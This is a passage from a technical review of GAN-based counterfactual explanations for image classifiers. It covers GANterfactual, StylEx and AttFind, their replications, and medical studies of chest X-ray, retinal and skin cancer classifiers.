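xGEM's blurry images make it an easy method to beat. The lower identity figure for age is to be expected, since age affects the whole face and a smile only part of it. On X-rays the system kept the shape and size of the lungs but struggled with finer anatomy, such as the collar bones.

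Singla and colleagues also varied the weight of each loss on the age task. Without the pixel losses, face recognition never matched the altered image to the original person. Without the loss on the classifier's output, face recognition matched the two 99.4% of the time, and FID improved from 53.4 to 44.9. Making the classifier's output follow the request can therefore reduce realism and the preservation of identity, much as editability reduces accuracy in inversion. But the share of matches didn't fall steadily as that loss's weight increased. It was 72.2% at a weight of 1, 96.8% at 10 and 42.2% at 100, so anyone who trains such a system has to find the balance by trial.

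### Translating one class into another

Turning a healthy X-ray into a diseased one is a form of image-to-image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. CycleGAN, a system for such tasks, trains a network T to turn images of class X into images of class Y, and a network U to do the reverse. Each network has a discriminator that compares its output with real images of the target class. Because no one has X-rays of the same patient that differ only in the disease, CycleGAN also uses a cycle loss, which penalizes differences between U(T(x)) and the original x.

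Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, point out that this translates between the labels in the dataset and ignores the classifier. A classifier may use only some of the features that distinguish the classes, and it makes mistakes. They therefore added a loss on its output C, a pair of probabilities for X and Y:

$$L_{\text{counter}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big\|C(T(x))-(0,1)\big\|_2^2+\mathbb{E}_y\big\|C(U(y))-(1,0)\big\|_2^2$$

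The first term is zero when the classifier is certain that every image translated from X belongs to Y, and the second is zero when it is certain that every image translated from Y belongs to X. Another loss keeps an image unchanged if it already belongs to the target class.

Mertes and colleagues trained two translation networks and two discriminators on 10,403 X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels. The classifier, a modified AlexNet with an accuracy of 91.7%, stayed fixed. After training, an explanation needs only one pass through one translation network. Explaining a different classifier would require training the networks again.

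They then translated 2,972 test images and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed:

| | All images | Labelled normal | Labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 37.75% | 34.58% | 42.43% |
| With the classifier's output in the loss | 94.68% | 99.77% | 87.19% |

When the ordinary CycleGAN translated an image to look like the other class in the dataset, the classifier's prediction usually stayed the same, so these translations are a poor guide to what the classifier uses. The higher flip rate with the added loss shows that the loss works, but not that the visible changes caused the flips. The networks have no narrow latent code to limit their edits, so they can alter pixels quite freely, and only the discriminators and the pixel losses restrain them from adding an adversarial pattern.

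There is also no latent walk, so the image does not approach the decision boundary gradually. Mertes and colleagues set the loss target to complete certainty because they wanted counterfactuals that non-experts could read easily. They note that a target such as (0.49, 0.51) would give images closer to the boundary. In their user study, people could move a slider between the original and translated images, but it only blended the two.

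Matsui, Taki and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer*, used StarGAN with an added loss on the classifier's output to translate between maps of brain activity from seven tasks. StarGAN needs only one network, which receives the target class along with the image. A separate network for each direction between each pair of classes would require 42. Feeding the result back into the network up to eight times exaggerated subtle patterns that affected the classifier's decision, producing a series of images without moving through a latent space.

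### All the attributes change together

*Explaining in Style* criticizes GANalyze and Progressive Exaggeration for changing every relevant attribute at once. *DISSECT* (2021) notes that Progressive Exaggeration finds only one way to change the classifier's decision. GANterfactual has the same problem because its loss depends on the final prediction and not on which features produced it.

The requirement to stay close to the original makes this worse. Suppose the "old" logit from the earlier example falls by 0.4 for each unit the glasses fade and by 0.3 for each unit the wrinkles fade, and the two directions are perpendicular. The steepest direction combines them, with a slope of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and reaches the boundary in 4.4 units. Fading the glasses alone would take 5.5 units, and fading the wrinkles alone would take 7.3, so the shortest route changes both. Glasses account for 1.4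 of the fall in the logit and wrinkles for 0.8, but the final picture shows only that both have faded.

Singla and colleagues trained a smile classifier on portraits in which all the smiling people were men. When they edited images so that the classifier would label them as not smiling, 35% also changed gender, compared with 8% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

Goetschalckx and colleagues tried to isolate one attribute, object size, by training a new direction with a scorer that measured only size. Enlarging the object made pictures easier to remember, but over the whole range tested it raised the log odds of recognition by only about 0.18, compared with 0.77 for the memorability direction. Size therefore seems to account for only part of the memorability direction's effect. This approach needs a scorer for each attribute, and the attributes must be chosen in advance, whereas StylEx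 looks for single attributes without a preset list.

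## How can a counterfactual be split into separate attributes?

StylEx, the Google system from *Explaining in Style*, changes one attribute of a picture at a time and records how much each change moves the classifier's output. In the earlier example, a search made a face's glasses and wrinkles fade together. StylEx would aim for one picture without the glasses and another without the wrinkles, each with its own score. It first trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with the classifier to be explained. A second stage, AttFind, then searches the generator's StyleSpace for the channels that affect that classifier most.

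### Why an ordinary StyleGAN can miss what a classifier uses

StyleSpace is a sensible place to look for separate attributes because Wu and colleagues found single channels there that control features such as earrings. But their generator was trained only to produce images that resemble its training photographs, which it can do fairly well without capturing the details a particular classifier uses.

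One example is a classifier for diabetic macular oedema (DME), a swelling at the centre of the retina. A well-known sign of DME is hard exudates, small deposits that cover few pixels. Many real eyes are healthy, so a picture without exudates still looks real, and training against the discriminator does little to make the generator draw them. The StylEx team's ordinary generator drew only healthy eyes, so none of its channels could control exudates.

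### Training the generator with the classifier

To avoid this, the StylEx team included the classifier in the generator's training. Each training step on a photograph x goes as follows:

1. An encoder E turns x into a code E(x) of 512 numbers.
2. The classifier C, which does not change during training, computes its output C(x), and the system appends this output to the code.
3. The generator converts the longer list into styles and then into a reconstruction x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).
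4. A discriminator judges whether x′ looks like a real photograph.

The encoder, generator and discriminator are trained together. Because the styles come from the longer list, some channels can vary directly with the classifier's output. The encoder also makes it possible to explain real photographs without a separate inversion step.

The loss has four parts:

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{reg}}+L_{\text{rec}}+L_{\text{cls}}$$

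L_adv is the usual adversarial loss and L_reg is StyleGAN2's path length penalty. The reconstruction loss L_rec makes the encoder and generator reproduce the photograph:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\|x'-x\|_1+\text{LPIPS}(x',x)+\|E(x')-E(x)\|_1$$

Its three terms compare the pixels, the perceptual features and the codes of the two images. The classifier loss L_cls compares the classifier's probabilities for the reconstruction, p, with those for the photograph, q. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

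$$L_{\text{cls}}=D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

If the classifier gives the photograph a probability of 0.9 for "old" and the reconstruction 0.88, the loss is about 0.002. If it gives the reconstruction only 0.6, the loss is 0.31. If it gives a diseased eye a probability of 0.99 for "diseased" but gives the reconstruction 0.99 for "healthy", the loss is 0.98 × ln 99 ≈ 4.5.

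The penalty of 4.5 for a missing disease is heavy compared with the others. *[Re] Explaining in Style* (Van de Geijn, Kyriacou et al., 2022), an attempt to replicate StylEx, gives the StylEx team's weights as 1 for the classifier loss and the pixel term and 0.1 for LPIPS and the code term. A reconstruction with an LPIPS distance of 0.2 from the photograph thus adds only 0.02 to the loss.

However, the classifier loss compares only the classifier's outputs. A faint adversarial pattern that has the same effect on the classifier as an exudate would give an equally low loss. The other losses discourage such patterns but don't rule them out, so it matters whether people can see and name the changes that StylEx finds.

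### How AttFind chooses channels

AttFind starts from a set of images that the classifier assigns to the same class, for example faces labelled "old". It uses logits instead of probabilities, and it runs in a loop:

1. For each image, raise one StyleSpace channel by a fixed amount, generate the altered picture and record how much the "old" logit drops. Then lower the channel by the same amount and record the drop again. Repeat this for every channel.
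2. Average the drops over all the images, separately for each channel and direction. If the logit drops on average in both directions, ignore the channel, because its effect has no consistent direction.
3. Add the channel and direction with the largest average drop to the list.
4. Remove every image whose logit drops by more than a threshold t when that channel changes. The channel counts as explaining these images.
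5. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

Suppose that there are three images and three channels and that the threshold is 1. The table shows how much the logit drops when each channel moves in its better direction:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.93 |
| Channel B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
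| Channel C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

Channel A has the highest average, so AttFind chooses it first. A lowers the logits of images 1 and 3 by more than 1, so AttFind removes both images. For image 2, the only one left, B lowers the logit by 1.5 and C by 0.8. AttFind therefore chooses B, which explains image 2, and stops without choosing C.

Removing explained images favours channels that complement one another. If C lowered the logit of image 3 by 0.7 instead of 0.2, its average would be 0.80, and a simple ranking by average would put C ahead of B even though C explains no image. AttFind would still choose B second.

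A channel missing from the list may still affect the classifier's output. For example, C lowers the logit of image 1 by 0.9, which is just under the threshold. With a threshold of 1.3, A would explain only image 3, B would explain image 2, and C would be added to the list in the third round.

### Explaining a single image

AttFind's list describes a whole class. To explain a single image, the StylEx team selects attributes from the list in one of two ways.

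Independent selection changes one attribute of a picture at a time and returns those with the largest effect on the classifier's output for that picture. For one face, it gave five attributes that each changed the age classifier's output considerably, and they were not the ones with the largest average effect across all faces. When van de Geijn and colleagues applied it to a face, the top five were glasses, white hair, a covered neck, a receding hairline and shiny white hair. White hair and shiny white hair are nearly the same, so separate channels don't always give separate attributes.

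Subset selection looks for sets of attributes that together change the label. Testing every combination of ten attributes would take 1,023 tests, so StylEx uses a greedy search instead. It changes the attribute with the largest effect, keeps that change, then adds whichever remaining attribute has the largest effect, and repeats this until the label flips. This takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 tests. For one leaf that the classifier labelled sick, three attributes each had a small effect, but changing all three flipped the label to "healthy".

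In the earlier example, the logit for "old" is 2.2. Fading the glasses lowers it by 1.4, to 0.8, and fading the wrinkles as well brings it to about 0. A viewer would see three pictures with probabilities of 0.90, 0.69 and 0.50, and could tell how much each change contributed.

That example assumes the effects add up, but they may not. Suppose a classifier labels a leaf sick if it has either brown spots or yellow edges. If a leaf has both, removing only the spots or only the yellow barely changes the logit. AttFind and both kinds of selection start from single changes, so they could all rank the two decisive attributes near the bottom.

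### How often the edits change the label

The StylEx team tested the method on six classifiers, all versions of the small convolutional network MobileNet with an accuracy of at least 95%. For 1,000 random images per classifier, the team changed up to ten attributes and counted how often the label flipped. They also tested two weaker versions of the method, both using a generator trained without the classifier. One ran AttFind on this generator. The other picked the channels whose values differ most reliably between the two classes, as Wu and colleagues had done for known attributes.

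| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection, ordinary generator | AttFind, ordinary generator | AttFind, generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas with or without DME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

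The first two columns differ only in how they select channels. For faces, AttFind's channels flipped the label more than five times as often. A channel's values can differ between young and old faces without affecting the classifier, and AttFind avoids such channels because it directly tests each channel's effect on the classifier.

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, probably because a generator has to draw hair, glasses and wrinkles well anyway to produce convincing portraits. It made a large difference for leaves and wild cats, and for retinas the method worked only with this training. The StylEx team attributes the results for leaves and retinas to subtler and more localised differences between the classes. The ordinary generator lacked both the classifier loss and the classifier's output as an input, so the comparison doesn't show which of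 the two matters more.

The full method's weakest result is the 25% for cats and dogs, which the team attributes to the large visual differences between the animals. Changing 40 attributes flipped 94% of the images, but few people could make sense of an explanation with 40 parts.

StylEx also works with more than two classes. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the top attributes for the Brewer's blackbird corresponded to ones that the dataset's creators had listed.

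### Whether people can recognise the attributes

A flipped label doesn't show that anyone can see what changed. The StylEx team therefore showed people two animations of the same attribute changing in different pictures. The participants then had to say which of two further animations showed that attribute, so guessing would have been right half the time. The shares of correct answers for the top six attributes were:

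| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% |

People found the leaf attributes from both methods equally easy to recognise. However, the channels selected by Wu and colleagues' method flipped only 14.6% of the leaf labels, so those attributes had little to do with the classifier's decision.

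Other participants described the changes in one to four words. For every StylEx attribute but one, all the descriptions shared a word. This was true of fewer than half of the attributes in Wu and colleagues' selection.

Neither part of the study included retinas or wild cats, the two cases in which training with the classifier helped most. For retinas, the evidence is that the top attributes matched known signs of the disease. Lang and Mosseri (2022) mention hard exudates as an example in *Introducing StylEx*.

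Lang and Mosseri also stress that the method "explains a classifier, not reality", so the attributes it finds may reflect a bias in the training data. They suggest correcting such a bias by adding training images that compensate for it.

### Two attempts to replicate StylEx

Two groups published replications in May 2022 under the same title. Both had to write their own training code because the StylEx team's code depended on internal software and couldn't be shared. *Explaining in Style* also left out many of the settings. Lang and Mosseri had announced that the GANs' weights were available, but van de Geijn and colleagues found only one trained model, for perceived age.

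They rebuilt that model in another programming framework, copied its weights and ran AttFind on 250 faces. The top four attributes for age were the same as in the original: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and white hair. This confirms that AttFind works as described, but it doesn't test the training, because the weights were copied. For one face, the published probability was 17%, but both the released code and the new version gave 39%. Glasses came third here but were the top attribute in the original user study, so the order may depend on the images used.

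In a new user study with 30 people, 94% of the answers were correct for gender and 97.8% for age. The age animations came from the original authors, so the age result confirms only that people can tell those animations apart. Another 30 people described ten attributes from the face and pet classifiers. For eight of the attributes, at least 70% of the people used the same word. The other two were a change to the teeth, for which the most common word appeared in 30% of descriptions, and a change in skin brightness, for which it appeared in 37%.

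Training was much harder to reproduce. Van de Geijn and colleagues trained on 32 by 32 pixel images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9, which took nine hours on one graphics processor. The reconstruction error often stopped falling, and in some runs it never started falling again. One successful run had used a faulty classifier that labelled every image an 8, so it couldn't test whether training with the classifier helps. The original StylEx took about a week to train on eight processors. Because every new subject needs a new generator, van de Geijn and colleagues concluded that using StylEx widely is possible but seemingly impractical.

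Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) trained their own models on three datasets, using smaller images than the original study, and ran a user study with 54 people. The results supported the original findings. People could identify the attributes "to a certain degree", the attributes were distinct, and changing them was enough to flip labels. But the image quality was worse, so the numbers are not directly comparable with the original study's.

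They also found that FID rose with the number of attributes changed, so the pictures became less like real ones. A likely reason is that each change takes the styles further from the combinations the generator saw in training. Part of the rise could also come from moving the pictures towards another class, which changes the statistics of the set. In either case, a flip that takes ten changes is weaker evidence than one that takes a single change, because the classifier may respond differently to unrealistic pictures.

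### StylEx on medical images

Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, applied StylEx to chest X-rays. They trained a classifier and a generator for each of three conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses. At every training step they used both codes from the encoder and random codes. Van de Geijn and colleagues had tried alternating between the two, but their training converged only with the encoder's codes.

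AttFind was slow on these images. At 256 by 256 pixels, StyleSpace has 3,040 channels that affect more than the colours. Testing each in both directions on 600 X-rays requires about 3.6 million pictures. Atad and colleagues replaced the single channels with eight combinations of channels, which they found with principal component analysis, as Shen and Zhou's SeFa does for a generator's weights. Their version, EigenFind, needs only 9,600 pictures:

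| | AttFind | EigenFind |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipped, atelectasis | 94% | 94% |
| Label flipped, enlarged heart | 96% | 95% |
| Label flipped, fluid around the lungs | 94% | 91% |
| Search time | 12 hours | 5 minutes |

The two methods flip almost the same share of labels, but EigenFind separates the attributes less well. Radiologists listed the signs they look for in each condition, then viewed 10 healthy X-rays edited along each of the three most important directions per condition. Most of the main signs appeared, which suggests that the classifiers use medically relevant features, but each of the nine directions changed at least two of the listed signs. If a direction both widens the heart and alters the lungs, a flipped label doesn't show which change caused it. Some edits also added a pacemaker, which is a sign of heart disease but not part of the disease. A practical compromise would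 be to find the important directions with EigenFind and then test only the channels that contribute most to them.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) first trains a classifier on the task to verify that the images contain the relevant information. It keeps the classifier loss and the classifier's output as an input, but changes the attribute search to include known confounding variables, which vary along with the diagnosis and could account for an apparent link between an attribute and the diagnosis.

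### Keeping an existing generator

*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) criticises StylEx for requiring a new GAN for each classifier and for finding only a limited range of attributes. Several methods avoid training a new GAN by searching an existing generator. The StylEx results suggest that this works well for faces, where an ordinary generator did almost as well as a specially trained one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, choose the attribute first and then look for a counterfactual that changes only that. To change the mouth, for example, they use a face parser, a network that marks the parts of a face. They then find two sets of directions in StyleSpace: V₀, which changes the pixels of the mouth, and W₁, which leaves all other pixels almost unchanged. Both come from the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, as in Wang and Ponce's work, but with J computed only for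 the pixels in question. The search may move only along directions that belong to both sets:

$$\Delta u\in \text{span}(V_0)\cap\text{span}(W_1)$$

Suppose that a latent space has three dimensions. The first changes only the lips, the second changes the lips and the skin, and the third changes only the skin. V₀ contains the first two and W₁ only the first, so the search can use only that one. If the logit rises by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 per unit step along the three dimensions, the restricted search raises it by 0.2 per unit step, compared with about 0.81 for an unrestricted search. The resulting change is easy to name because it affects only the lips, but it accounts for only a small part of what the classifier responds to.

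Li and colleagues built twelve such subspaces, including ones for eye shape and lip colour, each from only one or two example images. To raise the score of an attractiveness classifier, the search made eyes bigger and lips redder. But some edits also changed other regions, mainly when the method used facial landmarks (points such as the corners of the eyes) instead of pixels. Li and colleagues note that these unintended changes can strengthen or counteract the intended one, and that their subspaces are a very small part of the latent space. They leave open how the rest affects the classifier.

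Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, measure how much each attribute matters across many images. They train a small network, the shift predictor, that takes a latent code and the desired attributes and outputs a new code. The generator itself stays unchanged, and its training data may differ from the classifier's. For an attribute A, with a for present and â for absent, and a classifier output of y (positive) or ŷ (negative), they define two scores:

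$$\text{NEC}=P(\hat y_{A\leftarrow \hat a}\mid a,y),\qquad \text{SUF}=P(y_{A\leftarrow a}\mid \hat a,\hat y)$$

The arrow means setting the attribute to that value. The first score, the probability of necessity, is the share of images with the attribute and a positive label that would become negative without the attribute. The second, the probability of sufficiency, is the share of images without the attribute and with a negative label that would become positive with it. Suppose a classifier labels 200 smiling faces attractive and 100 unsmiling ones unattractive. If removing the smile changes the label of 120 faces in the first group and adding one changes the label of 20 in the second, necessity is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.2. A smile is then often needed for the positive label but rarely enough to produce it. StylEx's flip rates measure something similar to sufficiency, but for ten attributes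 together.

The shift predictor also changes attributes other than the requested one. Alipour and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the pictures more realistic and reflects how attributes depend on one another. But it undoes some of the separation that StylEx is designed to achieve. If making a face bald also makes it look older, the score for baldness includes the effect of apparent age.

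*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) splits a counterfactual into attributes after finding it. The method locates each photograph in StyleSpace, using an inversion like Abdal and colleagues', and searches there for a counterfactual. It then scores how much the counterfactual differs from the original in a set of attributes labelled in the CelebA portrait dataset. These scores worked well for classifiers of youth and attractiveness, but less well for gender, because CelebA has no label for hair length. AttFind doesn't need labelled attributes, since it tests channels before anyone has named them.

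## What have these explanations revealed about real classifiers?

Researchers who examine a working classifier with generated pictures often find that it responds to signs experts already know. Sometimes they find an unexpected cue, but the generator may have added it, so they need a test without the generator to confirm it. Most of the studies that have run such a test are medical, and researchers have rarely confirmed an unexpected cue.

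### Known signs in chest X-rays

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, examined a classifier trained on about 198,000 chest X-rays. They used a refined version of Progressive Exaggeration, the method whose generator takes the desired prediction as input. They turned the medical definitions of two conditions into measurements so that they didn't have to rely only on how the pictures looked.

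The test for an enlarged heart used the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates enlargement. A separate network marked the heart and lungs in each picture. When the generator turned X-rays with a low predicted probability of an enlarged heart into ones with a high probability, the ratio rose on average, and it fell in the opposite direction. Fluid around the lungs blunts the sharp angle between the diaphragm and the chest wall, and the pictures changed as expected for this condition too. The differences were highly significant for both conditions in both directions.

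The classifier's predictions therefore follow two signs that radiologists use. The averages don't show how much each prediction depends on these signs, because the same edits can also change other things.

Pacemakers are a less welcome cue. Atad and colleagues found that their edits sometimes added a pacemaker, and concluded that their heart classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. They listed age as another learned indicator. The generator in the 2023 study was less likely to reveal such a dependence, because one of its losses penalised removing pacemakers and other foreign objects. It still kept only 52% of the pacemakers, compared with 40% without that loss. In separate experiments, Singla and colleagues found that foreign objects mattered very little to their classifier. Both findings may be right, since the two groups trained different classifiers on different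 collections of X-rays.

### Eight medical tasks and a panel of experts

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a Google study, applied StylEx to eight classifiers of medical images. Most of them predict things that doctors do not normally judge from such images, such as blood pressure from a photograph of the retina, so they could well depend on signs that doctors don't know.

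For each classifier, the team shifted StyleSpace channels by four standard deviations in 1,000 images. They kept about ten channels that often changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then watched animations of the changes, five images per attribute, and discussed why each one might help the classifier. These are some of the results:

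| Prediction | Change that raised it | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflex | Known signs |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Less prominent blood vessels on the white of the eye | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probable confounder |
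| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possible new sign |
| Male sex | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier research |

Eyeliner doesn't lower haemoglobin, but low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. The team had trained the classifier to predict sex and age as well, and the eyeliner edit also raised its predicted probability that the person was female, which supports the panel's explanation. The panel added that the association might differ in people with darker skin or with eyeliner of another colour.

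One attribute, a pale ring around the cornea, reflected a peculiarity of the dataset. A thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar, even though both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained tended to be healthier. Plots of age against blood sugar and eye disease in the same data fitted this explanation. A classifier that learned this pattern would probably do worse in a clinic that keeps its sickest patients.

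For the classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays, more conspicuous bones increased the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Average bone density varies between racial groups, but the panel declined to treat this as a biological difference because environment and nutrition also affect bone density and the dataset did not record them.

Higher collarbones also lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Collarbones tend to look higher in X-rays taken from the front, usually at a hospital bedside. The panel had expected the opposite effect because Black patients are hospitalised more often. In this dataset, however, 75.9% of white patients' X-rays were of the bedside type, compared with 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays. The classifier may therefore have responded to how the X-ray was taken, although the panel considered the question open.

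How an X-ray was taken may also explain why exposure affected the prediction of an abnormality. Sicker patients more often have bedside X-rays, whose exposure varies more. However, the paper's results section links abnormality to over-exposed, darker images, while its abstract and discussion link it to under-exposed ones.

The proposed new signs also need caution because of how they were selected. One expert in each field chose which attributes the panel would discuss, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This removes obvious artefacts, but it can also remove the most surprising cues, so the list can't show what share of a classifier's cues doctors already know.

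The other reason is the quality of the classifiers. The team aimed for an AUC of about 0.8 or more. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Four of the eight classifiers fell short, with 0.79 for haemoglobin, 0.78 for blood pressure, 0.71 for smoking and 0.70 for blood sugar. The paler eyelid margins, one of the most interesting proposals, came from the blood sugar classifier, the weakest of the eight. The panel suggested that they might be a subtle sign of disease in the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. Testing this would require measuring eyelid colour in new patients, which the team leaves to future studies.

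### Five skin cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, went further by testing an unexpected cue. It examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. Two came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs that were in none of their training sets.

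The team also used Progressive Exaggeration but changed the discriminator. In the original method, the discriminator compares a generated image with real images that received the same prediction. If most photographs classified as malignant showed hairless skin, the generator would learn to remove hair from its malignant images to match the real ones, even if hair doesn't affect the classifier's prediction. DeGrave and colleagues made the discriminator compare generated images with all real images, which removes this incentive.

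They also generated a benign and a malignant version of each photograph and compared these with each other rather than with the original, so any distortion that the generator adds to every picture should appear in both. The pairs came from 100 dermoscopic photographs, taken through a magnifying device, and 92 ordinary ones, which made 960 pairs across five classifiers. Two dermatologists examined them without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version was meant to look malignant. They first described the differences in their own words, and later chose from a list built from those descriptions, to which they could add.

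Darker pigmentation of the mole was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually made the malignant prediction more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never been trained on. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a larger number of colours, both of which dermatologists use.

Other differences were in the surrounding skin, and the team found no dermatological literature establishing them as signs of melanoma. Hair in dermoscopic images usually pushed the classifiers towards a benign label. Prominent skin grooves did the same for Scanoma and ModelDerm. Brown spots and a pinker tint across the whole image each pushed some classifiers towards a benign label and others towards a malignant one.

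The dermatologists also said which picture in each pair looked more like a melanoma. Scanoma's judgments matched theirs best on both types of image, even though other classifiers were more accurate. Agreement with experts about the pictures is therefore a poor substitute for measuring a classifier's accuracy.

The team tested the effect of tint without a generator, by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs the same distance in many directions of a standard colour space and recording each classifier's output. Pinker photographs received more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. A camera setting or a different lamp could produce a similar tint, so the result matters for apps that people use at home.

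Of the unexpected cues found in these medical studies, tint is the only one that researchers later confirmed without a generator. Their test used the photographs on which the generators had been trained, so it did not check the finding on new data. It shows that the classifiers respond to tint, but not that tint is related to melanoma.

The team chose to test colour because software can change it without altering anything else. No reliable tool could add hair or skin grooves in the same way, so those cues remain unconfirmed. Colour was the only cue confirmed and also the easiest to test, which suggests that the lack of other confirmations reflects the difficulty of testing as much as the quality of the pictures.

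### Skin tone or lighting

Darker skin around the mole was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs, and it made malignant predictions more likely for all five classifiers. The effect was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which had been trained only on images of light skin. This dependence could partly explain why skin cancer classifiers do worse on darker skin, as earlier research had found.

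A darker background in these pictures could mean darker skin, but it could also come from dimmer light or a different exposure. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying. Camera makers have often tuned colours for light skin, so a classifier that is sensitive to lighting could still make more mistakes on dark skin. Photographing the same people under several lights would help to distinguish the two explanations.

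This is a harder problem than the smile classifier trained only on smiling men, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. The researchers had created the smile classifier's bias themselves, so they could check whether the edits revealed it.

### Searching for failures

The same tools can search directly for images that a classifier gets wrong. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) tried this on handwritten digits in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*. They left half of the digits clean and added blur and noise to the rest, then trained a StyleGAN2 and a small classifier on the mixture. The classifier reached 97% accuracy.

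They then looked for StyleSpace channels that lower the classifier's score for the correct digit. For each generated image they computed how a small change in channel j would affect that score, and averaged the results over many images:

$$g_j=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\partial\, C_i(G(s))}{\partial s_j}\right]$$

Here s is the list of channel scales, C is the classifier and i is the digit the generator was asked to draw. The channels with the strongest effects are the candidates. One backward pass through the two networks gives the values for all the channels of an image, whereas AttFind has to generate a new picture for every change. However, a gradient describes only small changes.

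The researchers started from the average code of a digit and moved one channel at a time until the classifier's probability for that digit fell to 0.5. Of the ten strongest channels, three added noise, three distorted the shape, three hid part of the digit and one made it fainter. Noise was already a known cause, since the researchers had added it themselves. They had not added any distorted or partly hidden digits, so those are only possible causes. To confirm them, one would look for similar shapes among the real digits that the classifier gets wrong.

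Another difficulty is that the search counts any answer other than the requested digit as an error, even when the shape has been distorted into a different digit. If the open side of a 3 gradually closes, the 3 eventually becomes an 8, and the classifier is right to change its answer. A person therefore has to check whether each failure is real.

The method also allows comparisons between classifiers. As images moved away from the centre of the correctly classified images in StyleSpace, a classifier trained only on clean digits lost accuracy faster than the one trained on the mixture. The digits 3 and 9 were harder to recognise under these changes than 0 and 7. Le Coz and colleagues had to leave out the most distant images because the generator drew them badly, so the comparison gives little evidence about extreme conditions. Handwritten digits are also far removed from the safety-critical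 systems they have in mind.

### Whether the pictures help people

A cue is only useful if someone can recognise it in the pictures. Singla and colleagues tested this with 12 radiology residents, doctors in specialist training. Each looked at six X-rays with the classifier's decision about an enlarged heart. They saw the decision alone, then with a heatmap, with a video from an ordinary CycleGAN, and with a video of the new method's counterfactuals, the last three in random order. They rated each from 1 to 5:

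| | Decision alone | Heatmap | CycleGAN | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment" | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| Changes are related to an enlarged heart | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Images look like a chest X-ray | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| Images look like the same patient | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

The counterfactuals were the only explanation that significantly improved understanding compared with the decision alone, but their advantage over heatmaps was not significant. The analysis treated the 72 ratings per condition as independent, although each resident gave six of them, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

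CycleGAN's images looked better partly because it often barely changed the originals. They flipped the classifier's decision in 43% of the cases for an enlarged heart, compared with 91% for the new method. The paper reports that 57% of the responses favoured the counterfactuals in the residents' final choice of the most helpful explanation, but its statistical table gives a mean of 0.24 for the same choice, which doesn't match.

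The written comments are more informative than the scores. Some residents complained that the heatmaps highlighted parts of the heart but not its border, which they need to judge its size. In 17 responses, residents noticed that the counterfactuals also changed the density or contrast of the X-ray, which are unrelated to heart size. The classifier may have learned a shortcut, but residents made the same comment equally often about CycleGAN, whose training does not use the classifier. Singla and colleagues say a deeper analysis is needed to find out.

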